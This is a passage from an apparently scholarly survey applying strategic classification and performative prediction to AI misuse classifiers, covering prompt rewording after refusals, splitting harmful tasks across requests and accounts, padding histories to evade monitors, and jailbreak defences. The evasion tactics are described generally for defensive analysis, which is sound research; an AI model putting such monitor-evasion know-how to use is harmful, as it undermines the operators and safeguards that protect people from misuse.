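Dong and colleagues also study how well a learner can perform against such people without access to their original features or their costs. The learner classifies one person at a time and adjusts. They measure its Stackelberg regret, which is its loss beyond that of the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier. Over n rounds with d features, the bound on regret is of order √n if nobody is strategic and √d · n^(3/4) if a fixed share of people are. Ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and about 316,000 for a million rounds and 100 features. The gap arises because the learner can use an honest person's features to calculate how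 its loss would have changed under a slightly different classifier. A strategic person might have sent different features to that classifier, so the learner can observe only its actual loss.

Even this weaker guarantee doesn't carry over to prompts. It assumes that the learner discovers each person's true label after classifying them, but an operator rarely finds out what a user intended. It also assumes that the cost of a change rises more than proportionally with its size. Dong and colleagues point out that if some change has zero cost and improves the score, people have no finite best response, because they can always gain by going further. A user of an assistant will stop once the request gets through, so he still has a best response, but their theorem doesn't cover this case.

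### When the accepted wording gets a worse answer

A request that gets past the classifier is often vaguer than the one the sender had in mind, and the answer is vaguer too. Suppose a classifier refuses a direct question but accepts a more general version, which takes any user 2 units of effort to find. The general answer is worth 40% as much as the full one to malicious users and 90% as much to the benign users whom the classifier wrongly refuses, because the benign users needed fewer of the details.

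| Users | Number | Value of full answer | Net gain from accepted version | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 4 | 3 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | give up |
| Serious attackers | 4 | 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | adapt |
| Determined attackers | 2 | 50 | 20 − 2 = 18 | adapt |
| Benign users wrongly refused | 20 | 4 | 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 | adapt |

The classifier reduces the total value of the answers the ten attackers get from 152 to 56, a fall of 63%. Of the 96 units lost, only 12 come from attackers who give up. The other 84 come from worse answers to attackers who get through, and a count of refusals would not include that loss.

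The percentage is only a rough measure of harm, which depends on what the missing 60% contains. Attackers who adapted have gained almost nothing if it includes the one step they can't work out for themselves, but they have hardly lost anything if they can easily look it up elsewhere.

Effort alone mainly deters people who didn't want the answer much. In this example, an attacker adapts if the full answer is worth more than 5 to him. Doubling the effort to 4 raises that limit to 10, which also stops the serious attackers, but the determined ones still gain 16 each. They would give up only if the effort reached 20, and at that level no benign user in the table would adapt either.

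The 20 benign users lose 2.4 each if they adapt, or 48 in total. If they don't realise that they can adapt, they lose the full 80. They would also lose 80 if the general answer were worth only 40% to them, as it is to attackers, because adapting would not be worth the effort. The classifier does some good here because the accepted version is a poor substitute for attackers but a good one for everyone else. The corresponding condition in the theory of scores is that qualified people must be closer to the bar. With prompts, the result depends on how much each group needs the part of the answer that the operator withholds.

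A refusal can reveal a difference in intent that the original wording hid. Suppose two people ask in the same words how a phishing email is put together, one to train staff and the other to defraud them. If the assistant refuses and offers a list of warning signs, the trainer may be satisfied, while the fraudster has to try again. Economists call this screening. What each person does next is therefore evidence of intent, though a trainer who needs a realistic sample for a drill will also try again.

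### Splitting a task across requests

A malicious user can also avoid asking for the harmful thing itself. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people used language models to apply for jobs fraudulently. They asked for help with each step of recruitment, such as cover letters and interview answers, just as honest applicants do every day.

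Suppose an attack needs answers to n separate requests, and the operator's rule scores each request alone. The rule refuses request i with probability rᵢ, which is the same for everyone who sends it. The attack fails if the rule refuses any of the requests, which happens with probability at most r₁ + … + rₙ. If Nᵢ benign users send request i, the rule makes N₁r₁ + … + Nₙrₙ false refusals on average. A rule that stops the attack with probability s therefore makes at least sN false refusals on average, where N is the number of benign users who send the rarest request.

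If an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless pieces, and 10,000 benign users send even the rarest piece, stopping half of all such attacks means at least 5,000 false refusals. A more accurate reading of the text doesn't lower that number, because each piece is harmless on its own. An attacker can raise it further by choosing pieces that many people ask for.

This problem arises because the harm lies in the set of answers as a whole and can't be divided among them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes this point about safety testing. It proposes measuring how much harmful information leaks across many responses, whereas most tests check whether a single response is permissible.

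Scoring by account can give much stronger evidence of malice than scoring by prompt. Suppose there are a million accounts and a task is split into five pieces. Each piece is sent by 10,000 benign accounts and the same 10 attackers, and 10 of the benign accounts belong to professionals who need all five. About 0.1% of the accounts that send a given piece are malicious, compared with half of the 20 accounts that send all five. The malicious share is 500 times higher, even though the classifier is no more accurate on individual prompts. (If benign users picked pieces independently, about one account in ten billion would send all five by chance.) Scoring by account still can't separate the professionals from the attackers, because both groups send all five pieces and so pool at the account level.

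Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction in tests with biology and cybersecurity questions. They report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. Llama Guard 3, a public guard model, reached only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. Having a model read each user's most suspicious prompts together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained guard. So an account's history is of limited use to a model that can't combine the evidence in it.

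Attackers can also respond to account-level scoring. They can pad their history with harmless questions, which pushes the suspicious ones out of a monitor that looks only at recent requests. A monitor that keeps the most suspicious prompts resists this better, but in the same tests padding still raised false alarms considerably. Attackers can also send each of the five pieces from a different account, so that each account looks like 10,000 others.

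Operators would then need to connect the accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar requests from all users and calls in a reviewing model when a group collects enough suspicious ones. In simulated traffic, it caught split-up cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that scored each conversation alone. The advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew. More benign traffic contains more harmless groups that look coordinated, such as a class working on the same homework (Khilar's example).

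Khilar's limit α/π applies in full only if some benign group behaves exactly like the attackers. The monitor will eventually detect any lasting difference, after an expected wait of about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D measures the average evidence in a week of traffic. For a false-alarm rate α of 1% and D = 0.1, the wait is about 46 weeks. Khilar also calculates that, in the meantime, a careful attacker who sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks could slip in only about 51 useful ones beyond the roughly 290 that ordinary traffic of that size would contain. This badly hampers someone trying to copy a model, who needs thousands of answers, but hardly affects someone who needs five. Detection is harder still in practice, because Khilar found no detector that worked properly when the colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of those monitored.

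### How well the model fits

Hardt and colleagues treat the true label as a function of a person's features, but people with different intents can write the same prompt. The free-rewording result still holds, because its proof only counts benign and malicious users and does not use any link between label and text. The threshold theorem does not carry over as easily, because it requires that people with the same features lose the same amount by changing them. A fraudster and a trainer who ask the same question lose different amounts when they settle for a vaguer answer.

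Operators also don't know these costs. They can have testers time a rewording, but v and w(y) depend on what strangers want and already know. The numbers in the table of attackers were assumptions, and modest changes to them would move the serious attackers from one column to the other.

Users also don't know the classifier's rule, though the basic model assumes they do. They learn it by trial and error. Suppose each rewording gets through with probability m, independently of the others, and takes effort t. A user then needs 1/m tries on average, and it is worth continuing as long as mv > t, where v is the value of an answer to the user. Cutting the miss rate m from 5% to 1% raises the average number of tries from 20 to 100, so getting an answer takes five times as much effort when the classifier stops 99% of rewordings as when it stops 95%.

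The true number of tries per person is probably lower. People learn from refusals which changes help, so the tries aren't independent. And once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it with almost no effort. If 1,000 people share one discovery that took 100 tries, that averages a tenth of a try each. But copying leaves a pattern that a monitor can detect. The testers who attacked the monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues reused the same variants from different accounts, which helped the monitor catch them.

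The biggest mismatch is in the operator's aims. Jury maximises accuracy, and with 10 malicious requests in 1,000 that favours having no classifier at all. Suppose instead that one missed misuse is as bad as L false refusals, and that a share a of malicious users adapt successfully. The classifier in the first example then prevents 9(1 − a) misuses at the price of 20 false refusals, so it is worth having if

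L > 20 / [9(1 − a)].

For the classifier to be worth having, L has to exceed 2.2 if no malicious users adapt, 22 if 90% adapt, and 222 if 99% adapt. For help with a rude message, L may not exceed even 2.2. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the classifier would be worth having even if 99% adapted.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the missed-attack rate and the benign pass rate separately instead of using accuracy, so an operator can weigh them as it likes. But it defines both for requests drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so a guarantee on either rate doesn't cover requests that users send in response to the guard.

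Wording can still be evidence of intent, despite two results that seem to suggest otherwise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model itself can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, but the models in the proof are contrived. The free-rewording result is more realistic, but it depends on the strong condition that everyone with bad intent finds an accepted wording and gets the full answer. Wording remains useful against people who don't bother to reword, don't know how, or have to accept a vaguer answer. The number of such people has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory.

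The opposite conclusion, that operators only need to make misuse take more effort, has more support. Most of the reduction in the table of attackers came from added effort rather than outright prevention, and in Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of what a detectable one gained. But added effort mainly deters the people who want the answer least. That works well against petty fraud, where the total amount matters, but badly if the main danger comes from a few people who will spend weeks on it. Benign users also face the added effort, and many will give up sooner because they have less at stake. Where there are details that only attackers need, operators can avoid this by withholding them.

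### A published game between attacker and assistant

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply a Stackelberg game to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. They treat a conversation as a tree of moves. In each round the defender commits to a reply, which may answer, refuse or redirect, and the attacker sees it before sending the next prompt. Unlike a model of single requests, this captures how a polite redirection can look safe and still give the attacker an opening for a follow-up question.

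The payoffs are much less realistic. If a conversation ends as a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. If it ends as safe or blocked, both get 0. A defender who refuses every request therefore gets 0, the highest payoff available. In one illustration, someone asks for a fun fact and receives one, but the defender's payoff would be the same if it had refused, so benign users have no effect on the solution. Attackers lose nothing by rewording or by getting a vaguer answer, so the game is the case of free rewording with a limit on the number of tries.

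Han and Zhu's stability condition is also weaker than requiring a best response. They count a conversation as close to equilibrium when the average success of nearby prompts is low, but what matters to an attacker is the best alternative. If 2 nearby prompts in 100 succeed, the average is only 0.02, yet an attacker who tries them all still gets what he wants.

The defence built for the experiments simulates attacks, remembers the prompts that worked, and blocks any new prompt whose meaning is close to one of them. Against an automated attacker with 200 tries at the model DeepSeek-V3, it cut the average number of jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 tries at Llama-3.1-70B, it cut the average only from 33.8 to 27.2. The attacker also kept finding prompts that worked. On DeepSeek-V3 with the defence in place, jailbreaks rose from 5.0 in 50 tries to 17.7 in 100 and 39.4 in 200, so the success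 rate per try rose from 10% to about 20%.

Han and Zhu conclude that the defence is precise and spares ordinary users, because simulated threats led to fewer than ten blocks per run. But every prompt in those runs came from an attacker's search, so the number of blocks doesn't measure how many harmless requests lie within the same distance of a remembered jailbreak. On sensitive topics there could be many. Han and Zhu could have measured this by sending ordinary prompts through the defence once its memory had filled up, but they report no such test.

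## Performative prediction: what retraining on shifted data can achieve

Han and Zhu's defence learns from attacks as they arrive. An operator can do the same on a larger scale by collecting recent requests, labelling them and retraining the classifier. But each round of training then uses data shaped by an earlier version of the classifier. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges and how good the resulting model is.

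### The distribution map and a biased coin

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that arrive while a model with those parameters is in use. Each data point z consists of features and a label, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

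PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model only has to be the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so an operator who retrained on those data would get the same model again.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without gaming, in which a navigation system recommends a side road to so many drivers that the road is no longer the fastest route. Similarly, benign users of an assistant may stop asking about a topic after a few refusals. Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) is the original population after everyone has made their best response to θ, with their labels unchanged.

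Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias that exists regardless of the prediction and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

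With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, ordinary learning on tosses from before there was a model gives θ = 0.2. Deploying this model makes the coin more biased, so retraining gives 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22. Retraining again gives 0.222, and further rounds approach the stable value μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.2222. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Real chance | Performative risk |
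|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias correctly. The optimal model overstates the bias, which makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. This gain slightly outweighs the accuracy lost by overstating.

Gaming usually works in the opposite direction, because the more weight a classifier puts on a word, the less the word reveals about the person using it. Setting ε to −0.1 models this. The stable value is then 0.182 and the optimum is 0.167, so the best model relies on the feature even less than the one retraining reaches.

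### When retraining converges

In the basic procedure, the operator deploys a model, collects the data it brings about, fits the best model for those data alone, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε. The theorem measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
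- β, the smoothness of the loss. Each data point pulls the parameters in some direction, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of the pull. β limits how much the pull can change when the data point or the parameters move by 1.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of the parameters, the loss has the shape of a bowl, and γ is its minimum curvature. In a steeply curved bowl, a change in the pull moves the lowest point only slightly.

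The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and the models G(θ) and G(θ′) that result from retraining on the data each brings about.

1. The two sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
2. On the data from θ′, the pulls at G(θ′) cancel out, because it is the best model there. On the data from θ, the pulls at the same point leave a remainder of at most βε times the distance between θ and θ′.
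3. A bowl with curvature γ has its lowest point within (remainder)/γ of any given point. So G(θ) and G(θ′) are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and θ′ were.
4. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By a standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one model then stays where it is, and all others move towards it.

If the best model is at the edge of the permitted range, the pulls may not cancel, but the same bound holds. The factor εβ/γ also determines how fast retraining converges. At 0.5, the distance to the stable model shrinks a thousandfold in 10 rounds. At 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds. Each round requires a new deployment.

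Perdomo and colleagues show that every assumption is needed by giving a counterexample for each, in which the data consist of a single outcome y that depends on θ.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining may never converge, however weakly people respond to the model. For example, let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ, where β and ε are positive. If θ starts positive, y is positive too, so retraining picks θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round picks θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though θ = 0 is stable.

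If the loss isn't smooth, it can have a kink where its slope changes abruptly. In the paper's example, with ε = 0.1, retraining makes the model parameter alternate between 2 and −5.

Even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, retraining can make the parameters grow without bound when the sensitivity ε is too high. For squared loss with y = 1 + εθ, the limit on ε, γ/β, is 1, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, θ converges to 2. With ε = 1, θ rises by 1 every round, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable model at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

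If the data can change discontinuously with the model, no finite ε bounds the change. Suppose y is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, again with squared loss. A model that predicts 0 makes the outcome 1, and a model that predicts 1 makes it 0, so retraining alternates between them. The optimum is θ = ½, but no stable model exists.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. The finite-sample version requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and the number of examples it requires per round grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where δ is the desired distance from the stable model and m is the number of features, counting the label. With ten features and a label (m = 11) and εδ = 0.1, that is about 10^11 examples per round, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound from a proof, so fewer examples may be enough, but the result gives no practical guarantee for data as varied as text.

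### How far the stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss on a data point changes by at most L_z times the distance the point moves, every stable model is within 2L_zε/γ of every optimum. Let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimum. Changing the parameters from the stable model's to the optimum's, while the data stay the same, raises the loss by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss is γ-strongly convex and the stable model minimizes it on those data. Letting the data respond can then lower the loss by at most L_zεd. Since the optimum's risk is no higher than the stable model's, L_zεd must be at least (γ/2)d², which rearranges to the bound.

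In the coin example the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.028. But the guarantee is weak when people respond strongly. Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.6, with θ between 0 and 0.5. Retraining still converges, to θ = 0.25, where the performative risk is 0.1875, but the lowest risk is 0.1, at θ = 0.5. The performative risk is now 0.25 − 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is concave instead of convex. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this can happen even when all the conditions for convergence hold.

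Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that an operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining once on the data its deployment produces, but confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how people respond to every other model.

In strategic classification, the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the rule that works best for the operator once everyone has responded to it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, because each side is responding to the other's current behavior.

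Retraining can miss the best threshold, as it does on Braverman and Garg's 100 scores. A threshold of 52 makes no errors once people have responded to it. Suppose Jury instead starts at 50 and retrains. People with scores of 48 and 49 climb to 50, joining the qualified person already there. A threshold of 51 makes only one error on these data, so Jury adopts it. People with 49 and 50 then climb to 51, joining the person whose real score is 51. Raising the threshold to 52 now appears to exclude two qualified people and one unqualified one, so Jury stays at 51 and makes an error every round. In fact, the two qualified people would climb to 52 and the unqualified one would not.

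With a threshold, a small change to the classifier can cause a large change in the data, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover this example. It does cover a population in which everyone changes their features by a small amount in proportion to the classifier's weights. Perdomo and colleagues simulate credit scoring this way, and they give the first conditions under which retraining provably overcomes gaming in such populations.

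### Two wordings and a hard block

Classifiers that block or allow requests are more like the threshold. Suppose a question has two wordings, A and B, that get the same answer. Each wording has 100 benign users, who never switch. Another 10 users are attackers who know the classifier's rule. They use A if the classifier allows it, use B if it allows only B, and give up if it blocks both. One missed misuse is as bad as L false refusals. After each round, the operator learns which users were malicious, which is a generous assumption, and retrains on that round's data alone.

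Let L be 15. In the first round both wordings are open, so all the attackers use A. The loss from their misuse is 150, which is more than the loss of 100 from falsely refusing A's benign users, so the retrained classifier blocks A, and the attackers move to B. In the next data, A has 100 benign users and no attackers, while B has 100 benign users and 10 attackers. The operator therefore reopens A and blocks B, the attackers return to A, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Blocking both wordings isn't stable either, because the attackers give up and both wordings then look harmless.

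| Classifier | Attackers who get an answer | False refusals | Cost if L = 15 | Cost if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow both | 10 | 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Block one | 10 | 100 | 250 | 3,100 |
| Block both | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

After the first round, the cycle always has one wording blocked, which is the worst option in both columns. Blocking is worthwhile only if L times the number of attackers left without an answer exceeds the number of benign users refused. Blocking one wording stops no attackers, and blocking both is worthwhile if L is above 20. But retraining on the last round's data compares the benign users with the attackers who used the wording before the block, although those attackers will switch to another wording afterwards. The more wordings there are, the higher L must be to justify blocking them all. With 50 wordings and 100 benign users for each, L would have to exceed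 500.

The cycle arises because a hard block makes the data jump. If the score for A is just below the threshold, all 10 attackers send A, and if it is just above, they all send B. A tiny change in the parameters can therefore move every attacker, so the response has no finite sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a thresholded prediction. In their example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Making the probability of refusal rise smoothly with the score doesn't remove the jump by itself, because well-informed attackers would all choose the wording with the lower refusal rate, even if the difference were small. The data shift gradually only if attackers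 differ, for example in what they know or which wording they prefer.

An obvious remedy is to train on all past data. With L = 300, the records contain attackers on both wordings after two rounds, so the classifier blocks both. It then answers no attackers, but it also refuses all 200 benign users. While the block lasts, the attackers stay away and every round adds more benign requests to the records. After about 30 rounds, attacks are too small a share of the records to justify the block. The classifier then allows both wordings, the attackers return, and two rounds later it blocks both again. The average loss is about 390 per round, far below the 3,100 of the cycle but nearly double the 200 of a permanent block.

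Farina and Perdomo prove that a wide class of training procedures leads to a kind of stability, however people respond to the models. Their result relies on regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, then picking one of the deployed models at random does about as well, on the data those models brought about, as any single model would have. This is the definition of stability, applied to a mixture of models. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T over T rounds for squared and logarithmic loss, and to 1/√T for other convex losses. For suitable losses, training on all past data makes the average regret shrink towards zero, and so does gradient descent, which adjusts the last model slightly instead of fitting a new one.

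In the two-wording example, gradient descent adjusts a refusal probability for each wording, raising it a little after a round in which misuse outweighed benign use and lowering it a little otherwise. When L is 15, each attack raises the probability by 50 small units (150 − 100) and each quiet round lowers it by 100, so both probabilities stay near 0. When L is 300, the steps are 2,900 up and 100 down, and both probabilities climb to nearly 1. In each case the classifier ends up close to the lowest-loss option in the table, although the theorem guarantees only stability. The calculation assumes that attackers know the probabilities but can't keep resending a refused prompt until it gets through by chance.

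### Stable but poor

The cycle depends on attackers knowing which wording works. If they have to find out by trying, their refused attempts stay in the data and retraining settles on a stable classifier, though not always a good one. Let L be 15 again. After the first round, the classifier blocks A. In the second round, each attacker tries A, is refused, and switches to B. The data now contain 10 attackers on each wording, and 150 exceeds 100 for both, so the classifier blocks both. The attackers keep trying both wordings and being refused, so the counts stay the same and the classifier stops changing. Its loss is 200 per round, compared with 150 for allowing everything.

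If each attacker tries 50 wordings, the same process ends with 5,000 false refusals per round to prevent misuse that is only as bad as 150 false refusals. Each retraining reduced the loss on the latest data, but each of the 10 attackers appears in those data 50 times, although each needs only one answer. An operator that counted each attacker once would notice that the refusals do more harm than they prevent, but only if it could tell which requests came from the same person.

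Accurate predictions can still lead to a poor outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be *multicalibrated* on the data it brings about, meaning that its predictions are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if predicting a 50% chance of an event makes it happen half the time, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, even if other predictions would have made the event nearly certain.

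### Neural networks and attackers with a memory

The original theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters. A probe trained by logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights can satisfy this, but a guard built on a language model can't. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead assume that the data depend on the model's predictions, not its parameters. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. If the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions, retraining converges to one stable set of predictions, or close to it if some averages of two networks' predictions can't be produced by any available network.

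In return, the theory requires a stricter measure of how much the data shift, the χ² divergence. It is finite only if every request that can occur under one model can also occur under the others. A disguise that nobody uses until a particular classifier blocks the plain version would violate this condition. Mofakhami and colleagues illustrate their theory with people who change a few features of their social media posts and resubmit them after a filter rejects them. Their example assumes that the filter rejects a post with a probability that depends on its score, and that the new features are drawn at random from the original population. That seems a fair description of an honest user, but an attacker would look for features that get past the filter.

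Attackers also remember what worked before. The basic framework leaves this out, because it assumes that deploying the same model twice always produces the same data, whatever happened in between. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one of its examples, groups learn about changes at different speeds, so the first responds to the current classifier, the second to the one before it, and so on. This could describe a new way of disguising harmful prompts that takes weeks to spread from one forum to the next.

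Convergence is harder when outcomes depend on previous outcomes as well as on the model. In the earlier squared-loss example, each retraining replaced θ with 1 + εθ, which converges for any positive ε below 1. Brown and colleagues add a term for the previous outcome, so that y = 1 + ε(previous y) + εθ. Because the retrained θ equals the previous y, each round now replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ, which converges only if ε is below ½. With ε = 0.6, θ converges to 2.5 without the added term and grows without bound with it.

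With memory, retraining still converges to a model close to the optimum if the response is weak enough. An operator can also wait for the data to stop changing after each deployment before retraining. In the example of the slow groups, this takes a similar number of rounds but fewer retrainings. Waiting would not help against a hard block, because letting every attacker move from A to B only makes the two-wording cycle slower. Slow attackers can help an operator who retrains at once, because those who still send the blocked wording keep the evidence against it in the data.

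### When responses are strong

Above the limit of εβ/γ = 1, retraining may fail, but another method might still find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no general method is likely to do so efficiently. Finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The problem is this hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Efficient methods exist when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, but the difficulty rises abruptly. For a tolerance of 0.001, some problems with εβ/γ no higher than about 1.07 are already hard.

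A separate result, which does not depend on assumptions about unsolved problems, is that any algorithm that learns about the data only by retraining on them needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. An operator could force the factor below 1 by strongly penalizing large weights, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful stable models as well as the difficulty.

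Looking for the optimum directly is no easier, since Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard for general costs. Anagnostides and colleagues add that in strategic classification it is hard to find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that can't be improved by changing a single label.

The hardness results concern finding a single stable model, so Farina and Perdomo's mixtures avoid them. The mixtures also need only a polynomial number of samples. But a stable mixture can perform poorly, just as a stable single model can. Like the hardness results for strategic classification, these results describe worst cases, so a stable version of a particular request classifier might be easy to find.

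### Measuring the response

All these conditions depend on how strongly people respond, which an operator doesn't know in advance. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate it in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the method and tested it more widely in a paper of the same title. Alongside the current model, the operator deploys versions with one parameter slightly changed, each to a separate group of people. From the differences in the resulting data, the operator can estimate how much the retrained model would change if the deployed one did. This is the local version of the factor in the convergence proof, so a value below 1 means that small differences between models shrink with retraining.

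Gao and colleagues report average values of 0.008 and 0.57 for two versions of a simulated loan market, 0.13 for a simulation based on data about pupils, and 0.07 for a system that learns whether a language model should answer a question quickly or slowly. In the loan market with the strong response, they also tested how well an operator could locate the stable model. After one round of training, a standard 95% confidence interval contained the stable model in only 4.4% of simulated runs. After 20 rounds, intervals calculated without the errors carried over from earlier rounds contained it in 92.1% of runs, and intervals calculated with those errors contained it in 96.6%.

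None of the four settings contains people who are trying to get past a classifier. The method is hard to apply to prompts because it needs a version of the classifier for every parameter, and a guard can have billions. An operator could vary only the blocking threshold, which takes two versions, but the method assumes that the data change smoothly with the parameters, and a hard block violates this assumption. The groups that receive the two versions also have to stay separate. An attacker with several accounts could try both versions and use the more lenient one, and a wording that works in one group can spread to the other within hours. The estimate would then mix the responses to both thresholds.

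## Decision rules designed to resist manipulation

An operator who can't measure how users will respond can look for a rule that works however they respond. Researchers have proposed relying on features that cause the outcome, giving less weight to features that people can manipulate, keeping the classifier secret, and accepting some people at random. They developed these methods for settings such as lending and hiring, and some work much better than others when the features are as easy to change as the words of a prompt.

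### Features that cause the outcome

A company that hires programmers might count applicants' contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule become better hires. If good programmers merely happen to enjoy contributing, applicants can raise the count without learning anything. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this example to define gaming and improvement in causal terms. They ask what a person's true label Y would have been if she had changed her features in response to the classifier f. The improvement that f brings about is

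I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is above 0, the classifier encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

A rule can encourage improvement without using a causal feature. In another of their examples, a feature X raises Y, and Y raises a second feature Z, such as a test score. The rule rewards only Z. Suppose that changing X by a and Z by b takes ½(1.25a² − ab + b²) in effort. Because of the −ab term, raising both together takes less effort than raising them separately, as when studying is the easiest way to a better score. The best response is then a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, so Y rises by 0.5 even though the rule ignores X. If the sign of that term were reversed, people would lower X by 0.5 and Y would fall. Predicting whether a rule encourages improvement therefore requires knowing how much effort the changes take, as well as which features are causes.

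Miller and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably design such rules without causal knowledge. Suppose two variables are related and people can change only the first. Some rule will get people to improve the second if the first causes it, but no rule will if the second causes the first. A method that always found an improving rule when one existed, and reported failure otherwise, would therefore reveal the direction of causation. Observational data generally can't reveal this, although experiments can. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a learner that has to anticipate both how people will change their features and how those changes will alter the outcomes.

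Causal features can also make a classifier more accurate. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that a rule using only causes can avoid all errors if people are willing to change enough. Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus a hidden thrift score, either +10 or −10, reaches 50. Anyone with an income of 60 or more repays, nobody below 40 does, and those in between repay only if they are thrifty. The lender sets a threshold of 60. If everyone is willing to raise their income by up to 20 to get a loan, all those between 40 and 60 do so and then repay. Those below 40 are refused loans they would have defaulted on. If people are willing to raise their income by up to 30, the rule still makes no errors, because the extra borrowers also repay. But if they will raise it by only 10, the rule rejects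 thrifty people with incomes between 40 and 50, who would have repaid.

This result requires the hidden factor to matter only within a limited range. Without that assumption, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result for classifiers trained before anyone adapts. If such a classifier uses only causes, its loss after adaptation stays below a fixed bound, which depends on how unpredictable the hidden factor and the outcome are. If it also uses features that are merely correlated with the outcome, no such bound exists, because people can change those features until the correlation is worthless. The causal classifier discards information, however, so it can do worse when people adapt little. The experiments support the theory on simulated data and on partly simulated data with real features, but none of them test how real people respond to a classifier.

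### Whether the content of a request qualifies

A user's intent influences what they ask for, which in turn influences their words, so the content of a request is not a causal feature for a classifier of intent. Asking a vaguer question does not change a fraudster's intent. I(f) is therefore 0 for any classifier whose label is the sender's intent, and every response to such a classifier is gaming by this definition.

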